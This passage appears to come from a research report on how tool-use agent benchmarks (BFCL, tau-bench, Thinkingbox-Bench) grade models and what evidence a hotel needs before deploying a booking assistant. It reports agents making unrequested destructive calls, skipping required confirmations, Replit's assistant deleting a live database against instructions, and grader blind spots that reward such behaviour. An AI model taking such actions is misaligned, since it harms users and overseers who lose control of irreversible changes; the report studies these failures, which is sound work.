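The grading rules differ on the turn where something is missing. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the grader skips this turn because the reference contains no calls to compare with the model's. In one conversation, the user wants to buy 100 shares at $150 but doesn't name the company. The user's next message gives Apple's stock symbol, AAPL, whatever the model did.

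GPT-5.4 asked which stock the user meant, placed the order once it had the symbol, and passed. When Liu and Han told it not to ask questions, it tried to buy a stock called PROM and the trading service rejected the symbol, but it still passed. Qwen3.6-27B guessed AAPL and bought the shares immediately. It made no call on the next turn, the turn on which the reference answer includes the purchase, and failed.

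BFCL checked this turn for eight days in 2024. Its developers then removed the check, explaining that they would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the information. A model therefore earns no credit for asking a question on this turn, although asking leaves the services unchanged for the next turn.

Liu and Han built a better test from requests already in BFCL, where each incomplete request has a complete counterpart in the base version. They used 223 such pairs in which the requested action changes something, such as placing an order or moving a file. A model should attempt the action when the request is complete and hold back when it isn't. A model that always acts, or never does, would average 50%.

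| Model | BFCL score on the incomplete versions | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
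| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

The top six models' averages are too close to rank with confidence, but their BFCL scores are up to 26 points apart, so most of that difference must come from something other than knowing when to ask. A buyer who used the missing-argument score to find a model that asks good questions would mostly be measuring how well each model handled the other turns. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) independently examined the same weakness by looking for conversations that pass even though the model never took the right action on the key turn.

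Liu and Han also tested how easily a prompt could change the score. They told GPT-5.4 to act immediately if it had enough information, and not to ask questions or refuse. Its score rose by 13.5 points on the missing-argument version (from 31.5% to 45.0%), by 16.0 points on the missing-function version, and by 23.5 points on a set of 153 base conversations. On the 223 pairs, it acted more often both when it should and when it shouldn't have, so its average barely changed.

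Much of this gain reflects better behaviour. In about 55% of the 83 conversations that changed from fail to pass, the model had originally asked for information, received it, and then stopped making calls on a later turn. In one case it did nothing for three turns in a row, although the user wanted it to buy shares, look up an order and send a message. A real customer would also call that a failure. But the prompt also doubled how often GPT-5.4 attempted an action while a detail was still missing, from 11.4% to 22.8% of the missing-argument items, and the grader did not penalise this on the turn itself.

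The opposite prompt told Gemma 4 31B to ask before acting on an incomplete request. With this prompt, the model's average on the pairs rose by 4.5 points, but its BFCL score fell on three of the four versions.

### Deletions and payments nobody requested

To find out what the official score misses, Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 128 functions in BFCL's simulators and compared the services before and after. They found that 79 functions only read information and 49 change something. Two people and two Claude models then judged which of the 49 were destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world. One vote was enough to list a function, so the final 24 include pressing a brake pedal as well as deleting a file and booking a flight.

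In the base version's reference answers, 322 of the 734 turns contain at least one destructive call. None of these calls follows a confirmation from the user.

The researchers then replayed logged conversations from 13 models. They marked a conversation as failed if the model made a destructive call that isn't in the reference, or repeated a change that should happen only once, such as sending the same message twice. Each cell in this table shows the official score, then the stricter one.

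| Version | Llama-xLAM-2-8B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | xLAM-2-3B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.0 → 62.5 | 71.5 → 69.0 | 72.5 → 68.5 | 58.0 → 54.5 |
| Missing function | 72.0 → 50.0 | 66.5 → 55.5 | 57.5 → 36.0 | 49.5 → 42.0 |
| Missing argument | 64.5 → 47.5 | 55.5 → 49.0 | 57.5 → 47.0 | 42.5 → 36.5 |
| Long context | 67.0 → 54.5 | 66.0 → 63.0 | 45.0 → 42.0 | 46.5 → 42.5 |
| Average | 70.1 → 53.6 | 64.9 → 59.1 | 58.1 → 48.4 | 49.1 → 43.9 |

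Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small specialised model, beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 on every version under the official grading rules but loses to it on every version under the stricter ones. In the base conversations, it made 48 destructive calls that the user hadn't requested, compared with 17 for Sonnet. Both xLAM models lose the most points when a function is missing, because they tend to use a destructive one instead.

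The stricter rules hardly change the order of the other models. Eleven of the 13 models are open and have at most 8 billion parameters, and their two rankings of base scores have a correlation of 0.98. The reversal at the top therefore depends on one small specialised model and one large commercial one. The researchers' $100 budget for commercial models was too small to test Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1.

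Some of the calls that graders penalise may also be sensible. If the function for moving a file is missing, a model can copy the file and delete the original. Liu and Han replayed attempts to work around a missing function and found that 14% to 24% of those they could compare, depending on the model, ended in exactly the same state as the reference. *CAREFUL-Bench* would count the deletion in such a workaround as unrequested.

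Making unnecessary lookups is a less serious fault, but it still adds to the text the model has to process. In the base conversations, Sonnet made 459 lookups beyond those in the reference, and steps that the reference didn't need accounted for 15.7% of the text it had to process. The official score doesn't account for this extra text.

### A user who answers

Kovalenko and Redchych also gave BFCL's scripted user a few simple replies. The user says yes if the model proposes a destructive action that the reference includes for that turn, and no if it proposes a different one. If the model asks anything else, the user repeats the request. On turns that deliberately leave out information, the user still doesn't reply.

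Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. Most of the gain came from the 101 conversations in which the user replied at least once. Haiku passed 29 of these, up from 11 under the official rules. The official test had underrated Haiku by failing it for asking questions that a real person would have answered.

Other models gained little or nothing. Llama-xLAM-2-8B almost never asked, so it had nothing to gain. Qwen3-8B received 122 replies without improving, partly because it didn't reliably act on them. The user said yes 38 times, and after 15 of those replies it made no call. Sonnet gained 2.5 points on the base version, the only one the researchers could afford to run, but the gain could be due to chance.

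Haiku's gains came from clarifying questions. Models rarely asked for permission, even when someone could give it. Of the 800 conversations, 712 need at least one destructive call. Haiku completed six of those 712 with every destructive call confirmed and no unrequested destructive calls. Llama-xLAM-2-8B did so in one, and the other seven models in this experiment did so in none. Labelling the functions as destructive in their descriptions didn't measurably change how any of eight models behaved.

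The models asked for confirmation in only six of 712 cases, but the other 706 weren't necessarily mistakes. Nobody had told the models to ask, and a user who writes "post this" has arguably given permission already. A company whose rules require confirmation, as the shop's do in τ-bench, should still take the result seriously, because it suggests that these models won't ask for confirmation unless instructed to.

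### Errors in the answer key

Liu and Han checked 151 BFCL items that every strong model had failed, and people also reviewed a separate set of 100. They found 31 faulty items among the 800, or about 4%. In 22 of them the reference answer is plainly wrong:

- Two conversations have a credit card's expiry year off by one.
- The user gives a support ticket priority 5, and the reference enters 4.
- The user wants a post listing the two files in a folder, and the reference adds a dozen image files that aren't there.
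- The user wants a text posted "exactly as it is", and the reference strips out its quotation marks.

A model that follows the user's instructions correctly will fail these items. The true number of faults is probably higher, because the search was likely to miss a wrong reference answer that some strong model reproduced. The four versions also share most of their reference answers, so one error can count against a model up to four times.

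Sometimes the reference is right but the grader is too literal. One model reported a tyre pressure as "32.0 PSI" and failed because the reference had "32 PSI". A model can also fail for being cautious. In one item, a user pastes a password into the chat in plain text, and the reference answer is to log in with it. GPT-5.4 declined to use the password and failed.

*Forethought* (2026), which presents a system for tool use, reports similar problems in BFCL's multi-turn grading. Its reviewers found that the grader had failed correct work because the model took another valid route, formatted a value differently or did some setup that the reference solution omits. The reviewers spent about 89 hours, the same as the experts in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, so the two papers may rest on the same review. *Forethought* doesn't say that its reviewers were independent of the system it tests.

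Like BFCL, CONFETTI has these errors. When Agarwal and colleagues prepared its conversations for their own tests, they found reference calls that were wrong or had arguments that didn't fit the conversation. They had GPT-5 check every entry and suggest corrections.

### A grader that left the solution in the database

τ-bench has a fault of another kind. To find out what the database should look like after a conversation, its grader resets the database and carries out the reference solution. It never restores what the model had done. The first score is unaffected, because the grader records the model's result before the reset. But if a company's own test software grades the conversation again afterwards, it compares the reference solution with itself. A model that says goodbye without doing anything then passes the database check.

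Others had already reported the underlying fault. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, measured how it affected his results, because his software graded conversations this way. He had run four models through 4,320 conversations based on 30 shop tasks. To correct the scores, he replayed each model's recorded calls on a clean database.

| Model | Success with the fault | Success after correction |
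|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| All four | 94.3% | 65.5% |

The fault caused the grader to mark 1,244 failures as successes, but no successes as failures. It also made DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus look equally good. After the correction, DeepSeek scored almost nine points lower than Qwen.

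τ-bench's own software grades each conversation only once, so published τ-bench scores are not 29 points too high. Teams that build their own testing software around a public benchmark are at risk, but they can easily catch this particular fault by grading a conversation in which the model does nothing.

Chen also found that τ-bench accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one. In the earlier example of the customer returning a water bottle, a reply that gave the savings as $154.04 instead of $54.04 would pass that part of the check.

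### Can a model replace the database check?

An exact check needs a working copy of the service, which takes a lot of work to build. AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at PayPal that takes less work. Language models play the user and the tools, another model reads the transcript and infers what the database would contain, and a model judge compares this with the outcome a person specified.

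The paper's summary reports that people and the judge agree more than 90% of the time, but its appendix gives a lower figure for the most important question, whether the model achieved the user's goal. Two experts and the judge labelled the same 50 conversations. Their reported three-way agreement is 82.7% on that question and 94.7% on whether the simulated user or tools had made something up. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of conversations out of 50. Both fit an average over the three pairs of raters, in which case all three may have agreed less often than reported.

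The model that infers the database's contents was right in 46 of 50 checks (92%). At that rate, a conversation with several changes has a fair chance of containing a mistake, though the model rereads the whole transcript each time and can correct earlier errors.

Replacing the GPT-5 judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the scores of all five tested models by 5 to 12 points. GPT-5 fell from 85.8% to 75.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 76.1% to 65.8%. Both lost about 10 points, so there is no sign that either judge favoured its own family. The ranking of the five models stayed the same. A judge like this may be good enough for choosing between models whose scores are far apart, but its percentages are not reliable estimates of how many customers a model will satisfy.

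How often judges agree with people depends heavily on what they are judging. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), the automatic scorer and trained annotators agreed in 89.5% of cases on whether a task had succeeded, but in only 81.4% on the main cause of an error. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) used a model judge to look for invented content throughout the records of industrial AI agents, and human reviewers agreed with it only 64.9% of the time in one set and 59.7% in another. ToolTurns' judge has a further handicap because it can't see the results of calls from earlier requests.

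Exact rules can also reject answers because of their wording. *ToolFailBench* (2026) labelled the same answers with fixed rules and with two model judges, and the rules rejected some answers that used the right value but worded it differently. The judges agreed with each other more than with the rules. The average score across 19 models was 71.1% under the rules alone and 75.0% when all three labels were combined.

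Combining direct checks with a model judge may work best. Vaghasiya and colleagues built Tool-Veritas, a test that checks facts, such as whether a calendar entry exists, directly in the simulated service. A model judge assesses only what these checks can't cover, such as whether the reply was clear, and it can't overrule a failed check. The verdicts matched those of experts 95.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the four existing benchmarks the team audited. The comparison favours their own design, since Tool-Veritas has different tasks, but checking the service directly would have prevented a fluent reply from passing when the requested action hadn't happened.

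### Do grading faults raise or lower scores?

In their audit, Vaghasiya and colleagues found that the graders had failed some correct work and passed some incomplete work. Experts disagreed with 92 of 496 verdicts (18.5%), but the average score is off by less than 18.5 points because the two kinds of error offset each other. If they were equally common, the average would be right.

Training can raise scores further. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 720 of BFCL's 800 multi-turn items, rewarding it for matching the reference's final state and making all the reference's calls. On the other 80 items, its score rose from 11.3% to 85.0%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.3%. The researchers say they kept all versions of a conversation on the same side of the split. If they had, the test set would contain equal numbers of each version, but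 the numbers range from 17 to 23, so the model must have trained on other versions of some test conversations. They also merged the user's messages into one list of steps, which removes most of what makes the test a conversation. The result shows how much a small model can gain from practising on a benchmark, but not that it would serve customers better than Opus.

The faults don't affect all models equally. BFCL's rules lowered Haiku's score by about four points because it asks questions, but raised Llama-xLAM-2-8B's by more than 16 because they didn't penalise its unrequested changes. This helps explain the reversal in the scores Cho and colleagues collected, where a small xLAM model trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BFCL's single-turn tasks but beat it on the multi-turn ones. Kovalenko and Redchych tested the newer Sonnet 5.5, so theirs isn't the same comparison, but the small model's lead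 disappeared once unrequested destructive calls were penalised. This suggests that the single-turn ranking was more trustworthy in this case.

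## What evidence should decide whether a model is ready to deploy?

A hotel that lets a model take bookings will get the same few kinds of request thousands of times, so it needs to know how often the model gets each kind right. Most of the scores so far are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks in a test. Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure with τ-bench, called pass^k, which is the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed.

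### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose two booking assistants both succeed on 90% of attempts. Assistant A has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its chance of completing a task 20 times in a row, called pass^20, is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Assistant B always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth, group bookings, so its pass^20 is 90%.

The hotel can make B safe by sending group bookings to its staff, but no such rule would help with A, because any booking might fail.

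Without that rule, though, both assistants would fail 100 customers in every 1,000 if each kind of task came up equally often. A customer who makes one booking gets one attempt, so pass@1 is the better forecast of how many customers will have trouble. A pass^20 of 12% means that the hotel can't tell in advance which customers will have trouble, not that 88% of them will.

To estimate pass^k, Yao and colleagues run a task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

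pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the tasks

A task with 18 successes in 20 runs has a pass^2 of (18 × 17) / (20 × 19), or 81%. Its pass^20 is zero, because two of the 20 runs failed. Some researchers use the simpler formula (c/n)^k, which gives the same task a pass^20 of (18/20)^20, or 12%.

A model that fails a task 5% of the time still has about a 36% chance of succeeding in 20 out of 20 trials, so a perfect score on 20 trials doesn't prove that the task is safe.

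### 507 business tasks, 20 times each

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of 18 models 20 times on 507 tasks. Their benchmark, a Microsoft project called Thinkingbox-Bench, covers online retail, travel and hotels, car insurance, and internal support at a digital bank and a consulting firm. The companies are fictional, but the researchers modelled the tasks on confidential records of real support cases.

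In each run, the model gets a company policy, functions that read and change records, and an opening request that may leave out details the model needs. GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer and supplies more details when asked. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the records, and the grader checks their final state, as in τ-bench. A run fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room, away from the lifts and ice machines. The assistant asks for the booking reference, checks the reservation and says that it has added the request. But the booking's special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. To pass this task, a model has to record the preference, close the support ticket correctly and tell the guest that the room isn't guaranteed.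 Of these three requirements, a model judge checks only the last.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts, but its pass^20 was 47.5%. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The table shows how often six of the models completed each task.

| Model | Single attempts that succeeded | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
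| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

The 17.6% for Kimi comes from the simpler formula. Kimi passed 68 tasks on all 20 runs, which is 13.4%, whereas the 47.5% for Opus exactly matches the 241 tasks it passed on all 20. The choice of formula also explains why Microsoft reports a pass^20 of 25.3% for GPT-5.4 and the paper reports 30.6%, although both say it passed 128 tasks on every run.

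GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on single attempts, but GPT-6 Astra resembles assistant B and Kimi-K3 resembles assistant A. On three-quarters of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded every time or failed every time, so a company could find out which tasks not to give it. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 80% of the tasks. It could complete nearly all of them at least once, but that is useful only if something can check each attempt and undo the bad ones before trying again.

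Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, which words its replies differently from run to run. Model judges flagged 6.3% of a large sample of these replies for inventing or contradicting something important, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The flagged share was 1.7% in conversations with Opus and 10.4% in those with GPT-5.4, so the simulated customer may account for some of GPT-5.4's mixed results.

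Toloka, which helped Microsoft build the benchmark, argues in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that the repeated failures occur because models misunderstand what a policy requires. By this account, a retry produces the same wrong answer, and rival models fail the same tasks in the same way. The claim about retries is consistent with the many tasks that Opus and GPT-6 Astra never passed. The claim about rival models fits less well, because Kimi completed at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Opus never did.

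Toloka also says that models tend to err by not acting. But in the failures Li and colleagues analysed, unwanted extra changes were more common than missing ones.

### Failures that look like successes

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many would have looked successful to a less thorough grader. In 85% of them, the model ended the conversation cleanly with a final reply. In 81%, it had also made at least one call that changes records. In 67%, the last function result contained no error message either.

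A hotel that searched its logs for crashes and error messages at the end of conversations would therefore miss about two-thirds of failures like these. The records reveal much more:

- 78% of the failed runs left a wrong value somewhere.
- 43% made a change that nobody wanted.
- 25% left out a change that the task required.

On 477 of the benchmark's 507 tasks, the grader does not check what the model tells the customer, so a model could book the right room, give the guest the wrong date and still pass. The simulated customer also always cooperates and never changes goals or misremembers a fact.

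As on CRM-Agent-Bench, the overall ranking is a poor guide to which model will work best for a particular business. Opus ranks first overall but succeeded on 50.0% of attempts at the travel and hotel tasks, while GPT-5.4 succeeded on 68.1%. Those tasks need 8.8 actions on average, so a hotel with simpler requests could expect better results from both models.

### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

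Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that it hasn't. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA, a set of 165 research and reasoning tasks for general assistants, and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. They left out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

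They measure *outcome consistency* by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It also scores 1 if the model always fails, because the researchers wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy.

Two other measures concern the model's confidence. After each task, the researchers prompt the model to estimate the probability that it succeeded. A well *calibrated* model succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which its estimate is 80%. *Discrimination* is the probability that the model's estimate was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score about 0.5.

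Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in accuracy. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, but consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but some did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

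The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* illustrate this with figures for individual models.

| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, while consistency hardly changed. The consistency score gives full marks to tasks that fail every time, so it doesn't show an improvement that a customer would notice. The published figures fit three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. If there were three, GPT-5.2 gave mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, while the number of tasks that succeeded every time rose from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19. Most of that increase came from tasks that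 GPT-5.2 failed every time.

The same feature explains an odd result in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Consistency on GAIA*, where two models with 34.7% and 71.5% accuracy have the same outcome consistency, 0.70. An operator would learn more from pass^k, which counts only repeated success. On the airline tasks, pass^3 rose quickly, from just under 50% to about 70% in four months, though 26 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

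### A worked decision for a hotel

Whether a given failure rate is acceptable depends on what the failures do. Imagine a hotel group that wants an assistant to take, change and cancel bookings. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

| Quantity | Invented value | Where a real value would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 1,000 | The hotel's own chat and phone records |
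| Conversations that go wrong | 10% | Repeated test conversations with the hotel's own functions, then a trial with people |
| Failures that could cost money | 30% | Checking the booking records after each failed test |
| Costly failures that someone catches in time | 60% | Only real customers and staff |
| Cost of each one that nobody catches | $150 | Past refunds and complaints |

Multiplying the first four gives the number of harmful failures per day:

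1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.60) = 12

These cost the hotel $1,800 a day. If each of the 900 successful conversations saves $4 of staff time, the assistant saves $3,600 a day, for a net gain of $1,800.

A trial with people could reverse the decision, because the result depends heavily on the failure rate. In one comparison, an assistant succeeded about 14 percentage points more often with the most favourable simulated customers than with people. If the hotel's 10% failure rate came from similarly favourable tests, the real rate could be 24%. The hotel's assistant would then cause about 29 harmful failures a day, costing $4,320, while saving only $3,040.

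The hotel has to use real bookings, starting with a small number, to measure the share of failures that someone catches in time. That share depends on whether guests read their confirmation emails, whether they notice a wrong date before the free cancellation period ends, and whether the front desk spots a double booking. No benchmark can measure it, because simulated customers don't receive confirmation emails. A trial with paid participants would give only a rough estimate, because they wouldn't lose a real holiday if they missed a mistake.

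The hotel can also use this calculation to set a minimum score. If it will accept three harmful failures a day and the other numbers stay the same, no more than 2.5% of conversations can go wrong, so the assistant would need a pass@1 of at least 97.5% on tasks that match what guests ask for. Benchmarks usually give every task equal weight, but if 70% of guests only want to change a date, that task should make up 70% of the hotel's score.

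For comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 68.1% on the travel tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench. At that rate, the hotel would have 319 failed conversations and about 38 harmful failures a day. Its conversations may be easier than those tasks, but the hotel would have to test that.

### What the assistant is allowed to do

The same model can be acceptable in one role but not in another. The table continues the invented example and changes only the assistant's permissions and the safeguards around it.

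| Version of the assistant | Failures per day | Could cost money | Caught in time | Harmful failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only looks things up | 100 | 5% | 60% | 2 |
| Books, charges cards and cancels | 100 | 30% | 60% | 12 |
| The same, with a confirmation screen | 100 | 30% | 80% | 6 |
| The same, with group bookings sent to staff | 50 | 30% | 80% | 3 |

An assistant that only looks things up can't charge the wrong card, but its mistakes can still cost money. Rabanser and colleagues recount a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot said and ordered it to pay damages.

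The two roles also need different tests. For an assistant that answers questions, the hotel has to grade the replies, which Thinkingbox-Bench mostly doesn't do. If the assistant makes bookings, the hotel has to grade the records as well. It should check charges and refunds especially closely, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of rule violation that Rabanser and colleagues found on the airline tasks.

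### Can people make up for an imperfect model?

Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable, because programmers review the code before using it. They argue that a model which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. On this view, a hotel needn't wait for a model that scores 97.5% if it adds a confirmation step and hands difficult conversations to staff.

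In the invented example, a confirmation screen that raises the share of mistakes caught from 60% to 80% halves the harm, because the share that goes uncaught falls from 40% to 20%. A model that failed half as often would reduce the harm by the same amount, but the screen may well be easier to add.

But the hotel should build that screen into its booking software rather than rely on the model to ask. In the BFCL experiments, models almost never asked for permission before a destructive call when nobody had told them to. Instructions may not be enough either. Rabanser and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing assistant that made a purchase without the required user confirmation. If the software won't charge a card until the guest presses a button, the model can't skip that step. The screen should also show the hotel, dates and price from the actual call, since the model's description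 of a booking may differ from what it is about to book.

Confirmation works best for mistakes a guest can recognise, such as Salzburg instead of Vienna. It does little for a guest who asked for a quiet room, because the screen wouldn't show that the model had failed to record the request. A guest wouldn't see a change to somebody else's booking either. Missing and unwanted changes were common among the failures in Thinkingbox-Bench, so the hotel would also need automatic checks, for example for duplicate bookings. Some guests will confirm without reading, and a test with simulated customers can't show how many.

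Handover to staff works well when the hotel knows which requests cause trouble, as with assistant B and its group bookings. Letting the model decide when to hand over is harder. GPT-5.5's discrimination score of 0.72 means that in more than a quarter of comparisons, it was no more confident about a task it had completed than about one it had failed. It also gave those ratings after the task was over, whereas a hotel would need a warning before the model charged the card. These results don't show how good such a warning would be.

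Handover also reduces the savings. If the assistant passes 300 of 1,000 conversations to staff, the hotel still pays for staff time on those 300, including the many that the assistant would have handled correctly.

### Evidence from products in use

Rabanser and colleagues list several failures of released products besides Operator's purchase. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. A New York City chatbot advised businesses to do illegal things. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, users found that it became erratic in long conversations, and the company limited their length.

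These incidents show that serious failures get past companies' pre-release checks. They don show how often this happens, because nobody reports how many conversations went well. We also don't have test scores for the same products, so we can't use the incidents to tell how closely benchmark results match results in use. Google's study of an assistant in workplace chats doesn't make that comparison either.

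Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed several of these weaknesses before release. Testing whether Replit's assistant obeyed the same prohibition in different wordings might well have done so. But the researchers matched their measures to the failures afterwards and didn't test the products.

A company can make the missing comparison for its own assistant. Before launch, the hotel would record the failure rate it expects from its tests for each type of request. After launch, it would check a random sample of real conversations the same way and compare the two rates. If it expected 5% and found 12%, it would know how far to trust its next round of tests.

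### The order in which to collect evidence

Cheap tests should come first, because they can rule out a model before anyone pays for expensive ones.

1. **Single-turn checks.** The hotel writes a few hundred complete requests for its own functions, along with some that lack a detail or that no function can handle. These show within minutes whether a model writes valid calls in the hotel's format and holds back when it should. A poor result is a reason to reject the model or fix the function descriptions. A good one only earns it a place in the next test.

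2. **Conversations with the hotel's own functions.** A simulated guest talks to the assistant, which works on a copy of the booking system. The grader checks the final records, forbidden actions and what the assistant told the guest. The hotel should also run an assistant that does nothing, to make sure that the grader fails it.

3. **Repeated runs.** Running each task 20 times sorts the tasks into those that the model always, sometimes or never completes. Some of the runs should use different wording, since rewording alone can make a model fail. The model should have the same settings that guests will get, because a setting that sounds safer may not be. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that making models reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

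4. **Trials with people.** Participants who match the hotel's guests in age, dialect and familiarity with technology try the same tasks on the copy of the booking system. This corrects the failure rate from the simulated conversations and shows whether some groups get worse service.

5. **A limited release with logs.** The assistant starts with a small share of real guests and the fewest permissions that make it useful. It might look things up for a month, then make bookings that guests can cancel free of charge, and only later charge cards.

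Repeated runs usually cost less than the mistakes they can prevent. Kapoor and Stroebl paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. At that price, running 100 hotel tasks 20 times each would cost about $3,700, roughly what the invented assistant's harmful failures cost in two days.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* recommend setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before a model goes into production. They don't specify the scores, and an assistant that issues refunds needs different minimums from one that answers questions about breakfast. The hotel can derive its own from the number of harmful failures it will accept. It should do this before it sees any results, so that nobody is tempted to lower the minimums for a favourite model.

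A limited release has to be large enough to detect rare failures. If 300 conversations produce no harmful failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten a day at full scale. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 0.3%, or three a day, the hotel would need about 1,000 conversations with no harmful failures.

Those counts are meaningful only if the hotel finds the failures. Staff should compare the booking records with what guests asked for in a random sample of conversations, including ones that seemed to go well. They should also record who caught each mistake and when, because these records provide the only number in the calculation that earlier tests couldn't. When the model's developer releases an update, the hotel should repeat the 20 runs before guests use it.
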